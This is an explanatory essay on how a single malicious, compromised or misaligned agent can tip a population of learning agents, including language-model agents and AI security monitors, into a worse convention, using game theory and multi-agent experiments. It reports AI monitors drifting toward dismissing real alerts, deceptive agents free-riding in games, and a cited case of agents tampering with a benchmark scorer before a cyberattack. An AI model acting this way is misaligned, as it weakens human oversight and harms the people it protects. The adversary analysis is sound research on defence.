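# How one bad or misaligned agent can tip a population of learning agents into a worse convention

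## Conventions among learning agents and what makes one worse than another

Agents that learn from one another tend to settle on a convention, or common way of acting, and often more than one convention would last once every agent had adopted it. Suppose a company runs a dozen AI monitors over its network. Each reads security alerts, such as a large outbound data transfer soon after a change of permissions, and either escalates the alert to a human or dismisses it. When an alert is doubtful, a new monitor that follows the others' past decisions will escalate it if they have all escalated such alerts, and dismiss it if they have all dismissed them. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, built such a population from twelve copies of a language model and told each copy that it would earn 100 points for matching its partner's decision and lose 50 for differing,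 whether or not an attack was under way.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype agent that chooses whether to escalate or close an alert, and that got all six of its synthetic test alerts right. Wrongly dismissing an alert is worse than wrongly escalating one, because a wrong escalation wastes an analyst's time, while a wrong dismissal may close a true attack without further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes. A population of agents that has settled on dismissing alerts is therefore in a worse state than one that has settled on escalating them, and the question is how one or a few bad agents could move the rest from escalating to dismissing.

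### Games, equilibria and conventions

In economics, a game is any situation in which an agent's result depends on other agents' actions as well as its own. The agent's payoff is that result written as a number. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left.

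The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on this idea in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes a convention, on his account, as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity as long as nearly all the others conform. Some other pattern would have served in the same way. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

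A convention here is a pattern of behaviour that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. That expectation may be based only on a count of what recent partners did. *The Evolution of Conventions* (H. Peyton Young, 1993) models players who have incomplete information about past play, choose the best reply to what they know of it and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, such a group typically plays one coordination equilibrium almost all the time in the long run.

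### The basic game and its threshold

Most of the theory rests on a game with two actions, x and y. In the version used in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017), two agents who both choose x get 1 + a each, two who both choose y get 1 each, and two who choose differently get nothing. Here a is positive and measures how much better the convention x is than y.

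| Payoff to the agent | Partner plays x | Partner plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays x | 1 + a | 0 |
| Agent plays y | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the share of y-players among the partners an agent may meet. Playing x pays 1 + a with probability 1 − q and otherwise nothing, which averages (1 − q)(1 + a). Playing y averages q. So y is the better reply when q > (1 − q)(1 + a), and collecting the terms in q gives

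q > (1 + a)/(2 + a).

The threshold is about one half when a is close to zero, two thirds when the payoff for x is twice that for y (a = 1), and four fifths when it is four times as large. An agent does best to play x below the threshold and y above it, and both "all x" and "all y" are equilibria. An agent that leaves "all y" on its own sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0, so short-sighted agents can stay in the poorer convention indefinitely. The monitors' scoring rule has a = 0 because both kinds of match earn the same and the penalty affects both actions equally, so its threshold is exactly one half.

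An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than the alternative does. It is risk-dominant if it is the safer choice for an agent who thinks its partner is equally likely to take either action. In the basic game, "all x" is both, since against such a partner x has an average payoff of (1 + a)/2 and y has an average payoff of only 1/2.

The payoff-dominant and risk-dominant conventions differ in the stag hunt, where catching a stag takes two hunters and catching a hare takes one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives two stag hunters 4 each and two hare hunters 2 each. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant, but hare is risk-dominant because it averages 2.5 against a partner equally likely to do either, while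 stag averages 2. By the same algebra as before, stag stops being the best reply once more than a third of the population hunts hare. A second version in the same paper raises every payoff by one except the lone stag hunter's zero. Both conventions then have higher payoffs, but the share of hare hunters needed to break the stag convention falls to a quarter.

A good equilibrium can therefore be fragile, because its strength depends on how an agent fares when its partner fails to cooperate, and the size of the reward for success is a poor guide to that. In theory, small persistent shocks can favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, and *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses this long-standing result as a reference point for language models. Language models varied widely in how often they chose the risky cooperative action in the stag hunts of *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-based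 safety tests.

Even a convention that is both payoff- and risk-dominant can also be fragile because agents see only part of the population. Each agent applies the threshold to the partners it has seen, who may be a poor sample. Suppose a = 1, so the threshold is two thirds, and agents remember five interactions. An agent then switches to y when at least four of its last five partners played y. If 30% of the population plays y and meetings are random, about 3 agents in 100 will remember that many and switch, even though 30% is far below the threshold. Their switching raises the share of y that other agents see.

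### Three kinds of learner

A learner is an agent whose choices change with experience. The theorems and experiments cover three kinds of learner, which respond somewhat differently to a bad agent.

Economists mostly study noisy best-repliers, agents that look at what others have done and usually choose the action with the highest expected payoff in response, but sometimes choose another. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) gives two standard forms of this noise. Under uniform error, the agent acts at random with a small fixed probability. Under log-linear learning, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected payoff and β sets how strictly the agent follows payoffs, so mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. A run of mistakes can carry a population over the threshold even without an adversary.

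A reinforcement learner does not need to model the other agents. In the simplest case, it keeps a running score for each of its actions, moves that score towards each new reward the action brings, and favours the action with the higher score. When a share q of the population plays y, its score for x drifts towards (1 − q)(1 + a) and its score for y towards q, so the two scores are equal at the same threshold as before. But it updates its score for y only when it plays y. If it rarely does, that score stays at the low level it had when everyone played x, and the agent may keep playing x long after a best-replier would have switched.

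The third kind is a language model that carries a short record of recent interactions in its prompt. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game, in which randomly paired agents earn points for producing the same word. Each of 24 agents saw its last five interactions and the points from each. In a two-word version, agents that succeeded in their first interaction repeated the word 99.4% of the time, and those that failed switched 97.3% of the time. No prompt mentioned a population, but shared words still emerged across the whole group.

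It is fair to ask whether this counts as learning, because the model's weights never change. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) replace the live model with a table that gives the probability of each word for every memory the agent could hold. Earlier checks had found that such tables closely reproduce the live dynamics. The agent is therefore a fixed rule that maps memories to actions, and only its memory changes. However, in *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that the building block of these models gives the same output with a context as it would without the context but with slightly altered weights, although the model never computes that alteration. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that the process fits the mathematical definition of learning,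 while cautioning that the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples in front of it and does not explicitly encode what it observes.

These agents learn in the sense that different experience leads to different choices, and they forget when the record leaves the prompt. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), for instance, agents see the full history of a five-round game but start the next game with an empty one. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues gave their agents no memory, only the current opinions of all the others. The group's past was still reflected in those opinions.

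The same experiments by De Marzo and colleagues give some evidence that the theory of best-repliers applies to language models. For almost all of the nine models and hundred pairs of opinions they tested, the probability of choosing an opinion rose with its current support along an S-shaped curve. Log-linear learning produces this curve in a coordination game when a term is added for the model's own leaning.

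But language models do not reliably maximise their payoffs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds and often missed the action with the highest payoff. Acting optimally on the beliefs decoded from their internal states would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which tested contributions to a common fund against a shared risk, most models gave roughly the fair share at every level of risk, including zero. Several ranked the options correctly when asked separately but still contributed the same amount. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that language-model agents come to respond almost optimally if they update their beliefs and act on them in certain ways, but these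 experiments cast doubt on whether they do. A payoff-maximiser would switch at the fraction (1 + a)/(2 + a), but the point at which a particular model switches has to be measured.

### Two meanings of "worse"

In the basic game, y is worse for the agents themselves. Each gets 1 instead of the 1 + a it could have had, so all of them would prefer to move back if they could do so together. Anyone who watches their payoffs will see that something has gone wrong.

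A convention can also benefit the agents who follow it and harm other people. Sellers who all keep prices high do well at their customers' expense. Undercutting is profitable in any single round, so high prices are an equilibrium only among sellers who meet repeatedly and expect retaliation. Customary fees raise a milder version of the same worry. Young points to estate agents' commissions and lawyers' percentages that persist for years while economic conditions change. Passaro and colleagues cite a starker case from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated to tamper with the scorer of the benchmark they were working on. The outcome was a successful cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

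The monitors are another example. They score as well when they all dismiss as when they all escalate, so their scores would never reflect the harm, and they would have no incentive to return to escalating.

Many of the experiments involve neither kind of harm. Switching from one arbitrary letter to another harms nobody. When De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned, they mean that it has settled against the opinion it would reach from an even start, whichever opinion that is. Even Magistrali and Shani deliberately chose a borderline alert for their main scenario, one that is not objectively unsafe to dismiss. These experiments measure how easily a population changes its convention, which is a separate question from how bad the new convention would be.

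### The bad agent

Suppose one of the twelve monitors now dismisses everything. It is malicious if an intruder planted it for that purpose. It is compromised if it is an otherwise sound monitor that is following an injected instruction or drawing on a poisoned knowledge base. It is misaligned if its training gave it a goal its makers did not intend, such as clearing the queue as fast as possible.

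Researchers often model all three as a committed, or stubborn, agent, which always takes the same action whatever the others do. They do this because the other agents respond to its actions and have no access to its reasons. Brown and colleagues represent the adversary as an extra payoff of 1 for playing y, the same amount that one more neighbour playing y would add.

This simplification can underestimate or overestimate the damage, depending on the type of agent. A malicious agent can always choose to behave like a committed one, so an intelligent attacker with the same access should do at least as much damage as the models predict. A compromised agent may still respond to evidence some of the time and do less damage. A misaligned agent is unlikely to be the only one if the other monitors are copies of the same model.

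In the basic game, one such agent is not enough on its own. In a group of twelve where anyone may meet anyone, a single committed agent is one of each monitor's eleven possible partners, well short of the half it would need. It can succeed only if the good convention has a low threshold, the network is so sparse that a few agents interact with almost no one else, or the learners' own mistakes help it. Young thinks an individual rarely alters the course of a large population within a reasonable time, but allows that in small, close-knit groups one person may steer everybody to a new norm fairly quickly. Where one agent is too few, the relevant measure is the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention.

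Based on the payoffs alone, the change should outlast the agent that caused it. Once everyone plays y, the remaining agents have no reason to switch back when that agent leaves, since any one of them that switched alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. But real learners forget, make mistakes and have biases of their own, any of which might bring them back to the old convention. The first experiments with language models have found both recovery and lasting change.

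## When a single deviation unravels a good convention

A single committed agent can overturn a good convention without any mistakes by the others if its presence lowers the good action's payoff so much that switching becomes their best reply. Whether this happens depends on the rules of the game, the size of the group and which agents interact.

### One hare hunter in a small group

In one version of the stag hunt, two agents that hunt stag together get 4 each, an agent that hunts stag alone gets 0, and an agent that hunts hare always gets 3. An agent that thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from hunting stag, so stag is at least as good as hare only if p is at least 75%.

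If one member of a group of n agents always hunts hare and pairs form at random in every round, each of the others has n − 1 possible partners, n − 2 of whom hunt stag. The average payoff from hunting stag is therefore 4(n − 2)/(n − 1).

| Agents in the group | Average payoff of stag with one committed hare hunter | Best reply | Committed hare hunters needed to make hare strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
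| 4 | 2.67 | hare | 1 |
| 5 | 3.00 | either | 2 |
| 12 | 3.64 | stag | 3 |
| 24 | 3.83 | stag | 6 |

Among four agents, the three learners switch to hare and then earn 3 a round instead of 4. Among five, the learners are indifferent, but once one of them switches, the remaining three would average only 2 a round from stag, so they switch too. Among 24, one hare hunter lowers each stag hunter's average payoff by 0.17 a round and changes nobody's best reply.

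A group's size doesn't protect it from a single deviator when the hunt needs everyone. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which ten language-model agents succeed only if all ten choose stag. If they succeed, each receives 20. If they fail, those who chose stag receive 0, while choosing hare always yields 12. One agent that always chooses hare is enough to make every stag hunt fail, and the same would be true in a group of a thousand. Even without such an agent, choosing stag requires high confidence in the others. If each of the other nine independently chooses stag with probability r, stag yields 20r⁹ on average, which exceeds 12 only when r is above about 94.5%. With two agents and the same payoffs, the threshold would be 60%. After each round, the ten agents learn how many chose hare but not which ones, so they cannot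 identify the deviator.

### Weakest-link games

In a weakest-link game, the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's result, as the slowest worker sets the speed of a production line. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), people in groups of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own. Everyone therefore earned $1.30 if all chose 7, but only 70 cents if all chose 1.

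Each of the seven effort levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A player who goes above the others' lowest effort pays 10 cents a step and gains nothing, and one who goes below it saves 10 cents a step but loses 20. If one player always chooses 1, then in a group of any size, another player earns 10 cents by staying at 7 and 70 cents by dropping to 1.

In the first round, 33 of the 107 participants chose an effort of 7 and two chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort in all seven groups was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of participants were choosing 1. When the same two people played each other every round, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that the players were uncertain only about each other's choices, so confusion about the payoffs does not explain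 the fall in effort.

These groups had no planted bad agent, but ordinary caution had the same effect. They also never reached a good convention, and preventing one from forming is easier than overturning one that everyone already trusts.

Researchers have since used the game to study language models. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a version with ten players in two groups, where one low-effort player in one group lowers the payoff of everyone in the other group, however well that group coordinates.

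### Threshold cascades

The learners so far all switch at the same point. If they switch at different points, one agent may set off a chain of switches. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks.

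His example has a hundred people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts unprompted, which prompts the person with threshold 1. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred act. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the chain would stop after one person, although the average threshold would be only 0.01 higher.

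A committed agent has a threshold of zero. How many others follow it depends on their thresholds, and a single gap in the sequence can stop the spread. The twelve alert monitors are copies of one model with one scoring rule, so they should all switch at about the same point, without the graded thresholds that would let a deviation spread from one agent to the next. A population that mixes models with different leanings could have graded thresholds, and its average behaviour would not reveal them.

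The people in Granovetter's model respond to the whole crowd, but Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studied agents who respond only to their neighbours in a network. His population is infinite, each agent has a limited number of neighbours, and an agent plays an action when at least a share q of its neighbours play it. He defines a network's contagion threshold as the largest q at which the action can spread from some finite group to everybody. The threshold is 1/2 for agents on a line, each with two neighbours. On a square grid, it is 1/4 if each agent has four neighbours and 3/8 if diagonal neighbours also count.

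Morris proved that no network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. This settles a good deal for the basic game of x and y, where agents need more than half of their neighbours on y before they switch to it. In Morris's networks no finite group of y-players can take over by best replies alone, and it makes no difference to the threshold if the starting group never wavers. (In a small network, an agent whose only link runs to the bad agent will still follow it.)

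Hare, by contrast, becomes the best reply once a quarter of an agent's neighbours hunt it. On a line, one committed hare hunter makes up half the neighbours of each agent beside it. Those two agents switch, then their neighbours switch, and hare spreads by two agents a round until the whole line hunts it. On a grid where each agent has eight neighbours, one hare hunter is only an eighth of any agent's neighbours, so no one else switches. Three committed hare hunters side by side are enough to tip the whole grid, however large it is. The agents directly above and below the middle one have three hare hunters among their eight neighbours, so they switch. The agents beside them then have three as well, and the patch keeps growing.

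A close-knit group keeps hare hunting out if every member has more than three quarters of its neighbours inside the group. In one of Morris's examples, each agent is linked to everyone else in its community of m agents and to one agent in each of the two adjoining communities. The contagion threshold is then 1/(m + 1), so hare hunting cannot spread through communities of four or more agents. Some communities may therefore go on hunting stag while others hunt hare. Morris proved that such mixed equilibria exist for a wide range of payoffs if the number of agents within k steps of any one agent grows slowly enough with k.

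### Punishment that spreads

Some good conventions survive only because agents punish those who break them. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Like the sellers who keep their prices high, the players can sustain cooperation only if they keep meeting and expect retaliation for defecting.

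Cooperation is difficult to sustain among strangers who meet at random and cannot recognise one another, because a victim cannot find the culprit again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that cooperation is possible even then, with each agent knowing only its own experience. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects, and then defects against everybody.

Suppose 24 agents follow this rule and one of them defects. When D agents are defecting, each has a (24 − D)/23 chance of meeting a cooperator, so together they turn about D(24 − D)/23 more agents that round. The number of defectors after each round is roughly 2, 4, 7, 13, 19, 23 and 24, so nobody cooperates after seven rounds. Because the number nearly doubles each round at first, a population a thousand times larger would need only about ten more rounds.

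This spread also deters the agents from defecting. Each agent knows that its defection will come back to it through other agents, and if it is patient enough, that prospect outweighs the gain from cheating once. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, notes that the agents need surprisingly little patience because contagion travels so fast. The drawback is that a single accidental defection has the same effect as a deliberate one.

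Glenn Ellison softened the rule in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In one version, a random signal that everyone can see occasionally prompts the whole population to start cooperating again. These restarts are frequent enough that an agent that has seen only cooperation is just indifferent between continuing to cooperate and starting a wave of defection. An accident then leads to a limited number of bad rounds, and Ellison proved that cooperation survives small amounts of noise almost undamaged.

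Restarts repair accidents, but they do little against a committed defector, which defects again in the first round after each restart. Wolitzky describes a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya. If each agent has some small fixed probability of always defecting, then in a large enough anonymous population average payoffs fall almost to the level of universal defection in every equilibrium, however patient the agents are. This happens because an ordinary agent can imitate the defectors, and the population then behaves exactly as if it had contained one more defector from the start. In a large population that difference is too slight for anyone to act on, so the imitator goes unpunished. The theorem concerns a small share of defectors, which in a population of a million is still many agents.

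A defector does less damage if agents recognise their partners, because each can punish only the agent that cheated it. Among 24 agents there are 276 pairs, and a committed defector ends cooperation in the 23 it belongs to while the other 253 keep cooperating. This works only if the same two agents meet often enough to care about each other's future behaviour. Where they rarely meet again, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation still collapses unless partners also tell each other about everyone else's standing. Names must also be hard to replace, since an agent that can return under a new one escapes its record.

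Language models retaliate even without instructions to do so. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, paired copies of the small model Gemma 3 12B for 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and flipped 10% of their actions at random. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, and neither cooperated from about round 20 to the end. Across all the games without messages, agents told only to maximise their payoff behaved like strict versions of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. After a round of mutual defection, they returned to cooperation 9% of the time, compared with 22% when they could exchange messages. The pairs were fixed, so the retaliation could not spread to other agents.

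### One selfish agent among language models

Most experiments that put one selfish agent among cooperative language models use a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, fishing ends for good. In one test, four copies of GPT-4o fished for three months before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing about the earlier months.

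Across the fishing scenario and two others with the same arithmetic, the resource lasted the full twelve months in five of fifteen runs with a newcomer (33.3%), compared with eight of fifteen without one (53.3%). Average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, but the others argued with it and it reduced its catch to their level. Even without a newcomer, GPT-4o lost the resource in nearly half the runs, so the experiment did not start from a secure convention.

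In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four copies of GPT-5-mini, or of GPT-4.1-mini, sustained GovSim's shared resource in every run. The researchers then made one of the four uncooperative, in ways that ranged from open greed to threats and panic buying. The resource survived in 20% of runs with GPT-5-mini and in none with GPT-4.1-mini, and lasted an average of 6.0 and 5.2 months respectively.

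Simple depletion could account for much of the apparent collapse of the convention in these figures. In one of the plans the researchers generated for the greedy agent, it takes 25 tons every month. The cooperative groups had been taking about 10 tons per agent. If the other three agents keep to exactly that, the monthly catch is 55 tons, and the lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and is gone in the fourth month, even though nobody has copied the greedy agent. To keep the lake full, the three would have to cut their catches to about 8 tons each to make up for the greedy agent's extra catch.

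The paper's over-use figures do not settle the question either. With GPT-5-mini, 17% of catches were above the sustainable level, and one agent in four could have made all of those. With GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 34%, so some of the other agents must also have taken too much. But the sustainable catch shrinks with the stock, so an agent that keeps to its old quota ends up over the limit.

In its stag hunts, *Be Careful Who You Trust* separates what agents chose, what later agents could see of those choices, and whether the group reached its target. It warns against treating a sharp fall in successful coordination as proof of a behavioural tipping point.

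In another experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, a selfish agent exploited the others, but the convention survived. Four agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste, which cuts the harvest if it accumulates. One agent was deceptive, and the other three wanted the group to do well. When the agents could exchange messages, the deceptive agent earned 7.13 a round and the others earned 1.38 each. Without messages, it earned 3.76 and they earned 2.14 each. The deceptive agent often promised to clean but harvested instead, and the three honest agents cleaned more often with messages than without them. They could not keep a free-rider away from the apples, and they did not stop cleaning to punish it.

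*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the majority converted the defector. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Copies of Qwen Plus playing among themselves, without messages, gave nothing. When one copy of Qwen played with four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with messages but no manager to punish anyone, the group cooperated 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds. In mixed groups with two defecting models, Qwen and Grok 3, both models drifted towards giving nothing by the end.

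The payoffs suggest one reason why a second defector might matter so much. If k agents give all their tokens, each contributor ends the round with 6.4k. With one free-rider, the four contributors get 25.6 each, more than the 20 they would have if nobody gave anything. With two free-riders, the three contributors get 19.2 each and would be better off if nobody gave. This cannot be the full explanation, because the mixed group with Qwen but without Grok also cooperated at least nine percentage points less once it had no manager, so the identity of the other four agents evidently matters too.

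Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and counted any contribution above zero, however small, as cooperation. Qwen was also a learner in this experiment, so it could change its behavior. A committed agent would have kept contributing nothing, and the result doesn't show how long the four Claude agents would have kept cooperating in that case.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), in which one agent has more power over a shared resource than the rest, comes closest to showing a general change of behaviour. When all agents had equal roles, none of the ordinary ones took more than a fair share. Under a boss or a king, subordinates running on several models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did so within the first round or two. Replacing the titles with neutral labels made almost no difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models checked. However, a subordinate that takes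 too much in the first round has not yet seen the powerful agent do anything, so it is probably reacting to the unequal rules. An unequal position may therefore be enough to break a convention before anyone misbehaves.

### Whether the games are built to fail

A sceptic could say that researchers write these collapses into the rules. One misbehaving agent will ruin a hunt that needs all ten hunters or a lake that can never recover, so we learn little about the agents from these failures.

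The objection is right about much of the evidence. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* shows how much depends on the rules, because its ten players also play a resource game in which one selfish player does less damage. Each can take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever remains is tripled and shared equally. If everyone holds back, each gets 30. If one player takes 10, the other nine still get 27. The same selfish act would reduce a weakest-link group to its lowest level, but here it reduces the others' income by a tenth. The apple orchard can also withstand some selfishness, since two cleaners out of four are enough to keep up with the waste. That may be why one deceptive agent could live off it for 30 rounds without ruining it.

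Fragile rules also exist outside the laboratory. When each agent in a chain builds on the last one's output, or when a decision needs unanimous consent, the result depends on the weakest agent. According to the theory, adding more sound agents to such systems will not dilute the effect of a bad one.

Each monitor's decision has to match only one partner's, so the monitors are not in that position. With one committed dismisser among the twelve, a monitor averages about 86 points if it escalates and about −36 if it switches to dismissing.

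## How an adversary changes which convention noisy learners settle on

A bad agent that could never overturn a good convention alone may still do it when other agents make mistakes. Over a very long time, those mistakes move the population back and forth between conventions, and the bad agent can change how much of that time the population spends in each.

### How rare mistakes select a convention

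Suppose 24 agents play the stag hunt in which hare becomes the best reply once more than a quarter of an agent's possible partners hunt hare. Each agent fails to play its best reply with a small probability ε. If everyone hunts stag, 6 agents must make this mistake at about the same time before hare becomes the best reply for the rest, whereas if everyone hunts hare, 18 must do so before stag becomes the best reply. The probabilities of these two events are roughly proportional to ε⁶ and ε¹⁸. With ε at 1%, the population is about 10²⁴ times as likely to leave the stag convention as to leave the hare convention.

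The population spends nearly all its time hunting hare, and this share grows as mistakes become rarer. A convention is stochastically stable if noisy learners spend almost all their time in it in the long run as the noise becomes small.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) proved in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that ongoing mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric games with two actions and two conventions. If the worst possible payoff is the same for both actions, this is also the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In the basic game of x and y, an agent that fails to match its partner gets nothing whichever action it chose, so mistakes should select the better convention, x.

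Young proved a general theorem that also covers games with more than two conventions. It uses the resistance of each step as a measure of how unlikely that step is. A step has resistance r if its probability shrinks in proportion to εʳ as ε approaches zero, so a best reply has resistance 0 and a single mistake has resistance 1. Because probabilities multiply along a path, resistances add, and the path with the lowest total resistance is by far the most likely when mistakes are rare. With two conventions, we only need to compare the lowest-resistance path out of each. With more, we find the set of paths with the lowest total resistance that leads to each convention from all the others. The convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

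Which convention agents settle on also depends on why they depart from their best reply. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), agents explore more when they are doing badly. In the simplest case, learning selects approximate equilibria in which the worst-off agent does as well as possible, so an adversary might need to hurt only one agent to make a convention unstable. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) instead varies the agents' attitude to risk. Depending on the side of a threshold, the stochastically stable equilibrium is either the payoff-dominant one or the one whose action has the better worst case, which is hare in the stag hunt.

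### Log-linear learning without an adversary

In a network of log-linear learners, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the total payoff the action would bring it across all its neighbours. When β is large, the probability of picking an action that yields L less than the best one is about exp(−βL), so the resistance of a mistake is the payoff it loses.

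Suppose ten agents form a ring, each linked to its two neighbors, and the better convention, x, has an advantage a of 0.3. When all play x, each gets 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. The first agent to try y gets nothing, so its mistake has a resistance of 2.6. Each of its neighbors would now get 1.3 from x and 1 from y, so switching to y would lose them 0.3. Eight agents in turn must accept that loss before the last one, which then has y on both sides, gains by switching. The whole path from x to y has a resistance of 2.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 5.

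Moving from y back to x is much easier. The first agent to try x loses 2 in payoff, but its neighbours can then get 1.3 from x and only 1 from y, so they switch without a mistake. x then spreads round the ring in the same way, with no further mistakes. The total resistance is 5 for leaving x and only 2 for leaving y, so x is stochastically stable.

*A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019) notes that the same holds on any network. Let Φ be the population's total score, counting 1 + a for every link between two x-players and 1 for every link between two y-players. In the long run, log-linear learners play each pattern of actions with a probability proportional to exp(βΦ). No pattern scores higher than "all x", because every link in it counts for the full 1 + a. On the ring, "all x" scores 13 and "all y" scores 10, and the two path totals also differ by 3.

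### An adversary that poses as a neighbour

Brown and colleagues compared three versions of their adversary, which poses as a neighbour that always plays y and so adds 1 to the payoff for y of any agent it reaches:

- A fixed adversary knows the network, chooses which agents to reach and stays with them.
- A random adversary knows only how many agents there are and reaches a new random selection at every step.
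- A mobile adversary knows the network and everyone's current action, and chooses whom to reach at each step.

For each version they worked out how large x's advantage can be before the adversary fails. On a ring of ten agents, the adversary can make y stochastically stable if a is below these values:

| Agents reached at a time | Fixed | Random | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
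| 2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

On a ring of n agents, a fixed adversary that influences one agent succeeds only if a is below 1/n, while a random or mobile one succeeds whenever a is below 1/2. A moving adversary with almost no information can therefore do better than a fixed one that knows the whole network.

The resistances at a = 0.3 explain this. The cheapest paths, when the adversary reaches one agent at a time, are as follows:

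| Adversary | Resistance of leaving x | Resistance of leaving y | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 5 | 2 | x |
| Fixed | 1.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 4 | 2 | x |
| Random | 1.6 | 2 | y |
| Mobile | 1.6 | 2 | y |

All three versions of the adversary reduce what an agent loses by making the first mistake, because an agent that tries y beside the adversary gets 1 instead of nothing. A fixed adversary doesn't help the other nine agents switch, and each of them except the last still loses 0.3 by following. A random adversary may appear beside each of them in turn. An agent with one x-neighbour, one y-neighbour and the adversary beside it gets 1.3 from x and 2 from y, so it switches to y without needing to make a mistake.

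The random adversary does not slow the return to x. The ring always contains an agent it has not reached. That agent can try x with the usual resistance of 2, and x can then spread while the adversary is elsewhere. In general, leaving x has a resistance of 1 + 2a and leaving y has a resistance of 2, so the learners settle on y if a is below 1/2.

A mobile adversary that reaches two agents can defend y as well as attack x. When a lone agent tries x, the adversary connects to the y-players on either side, which gives the next switch to x a resistance of 1 − a instead of 0. An adversary that reaches three agents can defend y at both ends of the longest run of x-players while attacking that run. In a ring of ten agents, this makes y stable for any a below 9/10, and reaching more agents doesn't raise that threshold until the adversary reaches all ten.

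### Reach, noise and density

It seems odd that a random adversary gains nothing by reaching nine agents instead of one. The reason lies in how stochastic stability treats small probabilities. If the adversary reaches k of the n agents at each step, an x-player surrounded by other x-players switches with a probability of about

(k/n) exp(−1.6β) + (1 − k/n) exp(−2.6β).

As β grows, the first term outweighs the second, however small k/n is. A similar expression applies to an agent that tries x among y-players. There, the cases without the adversary dominate as long as the adversary leaves at least one agent alone. Brown and colleagues proved that the threshold is the same on any network for every k from 1 to n − 1.

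At any actual level of noise, k matters. With β = 2, an x-player surrounded by x-players switches about 0.6% of the time if there is no adversary, about 0.9% if a random adversary reaches one agent in ten, and nearly 4% if it reaches nine in ten.

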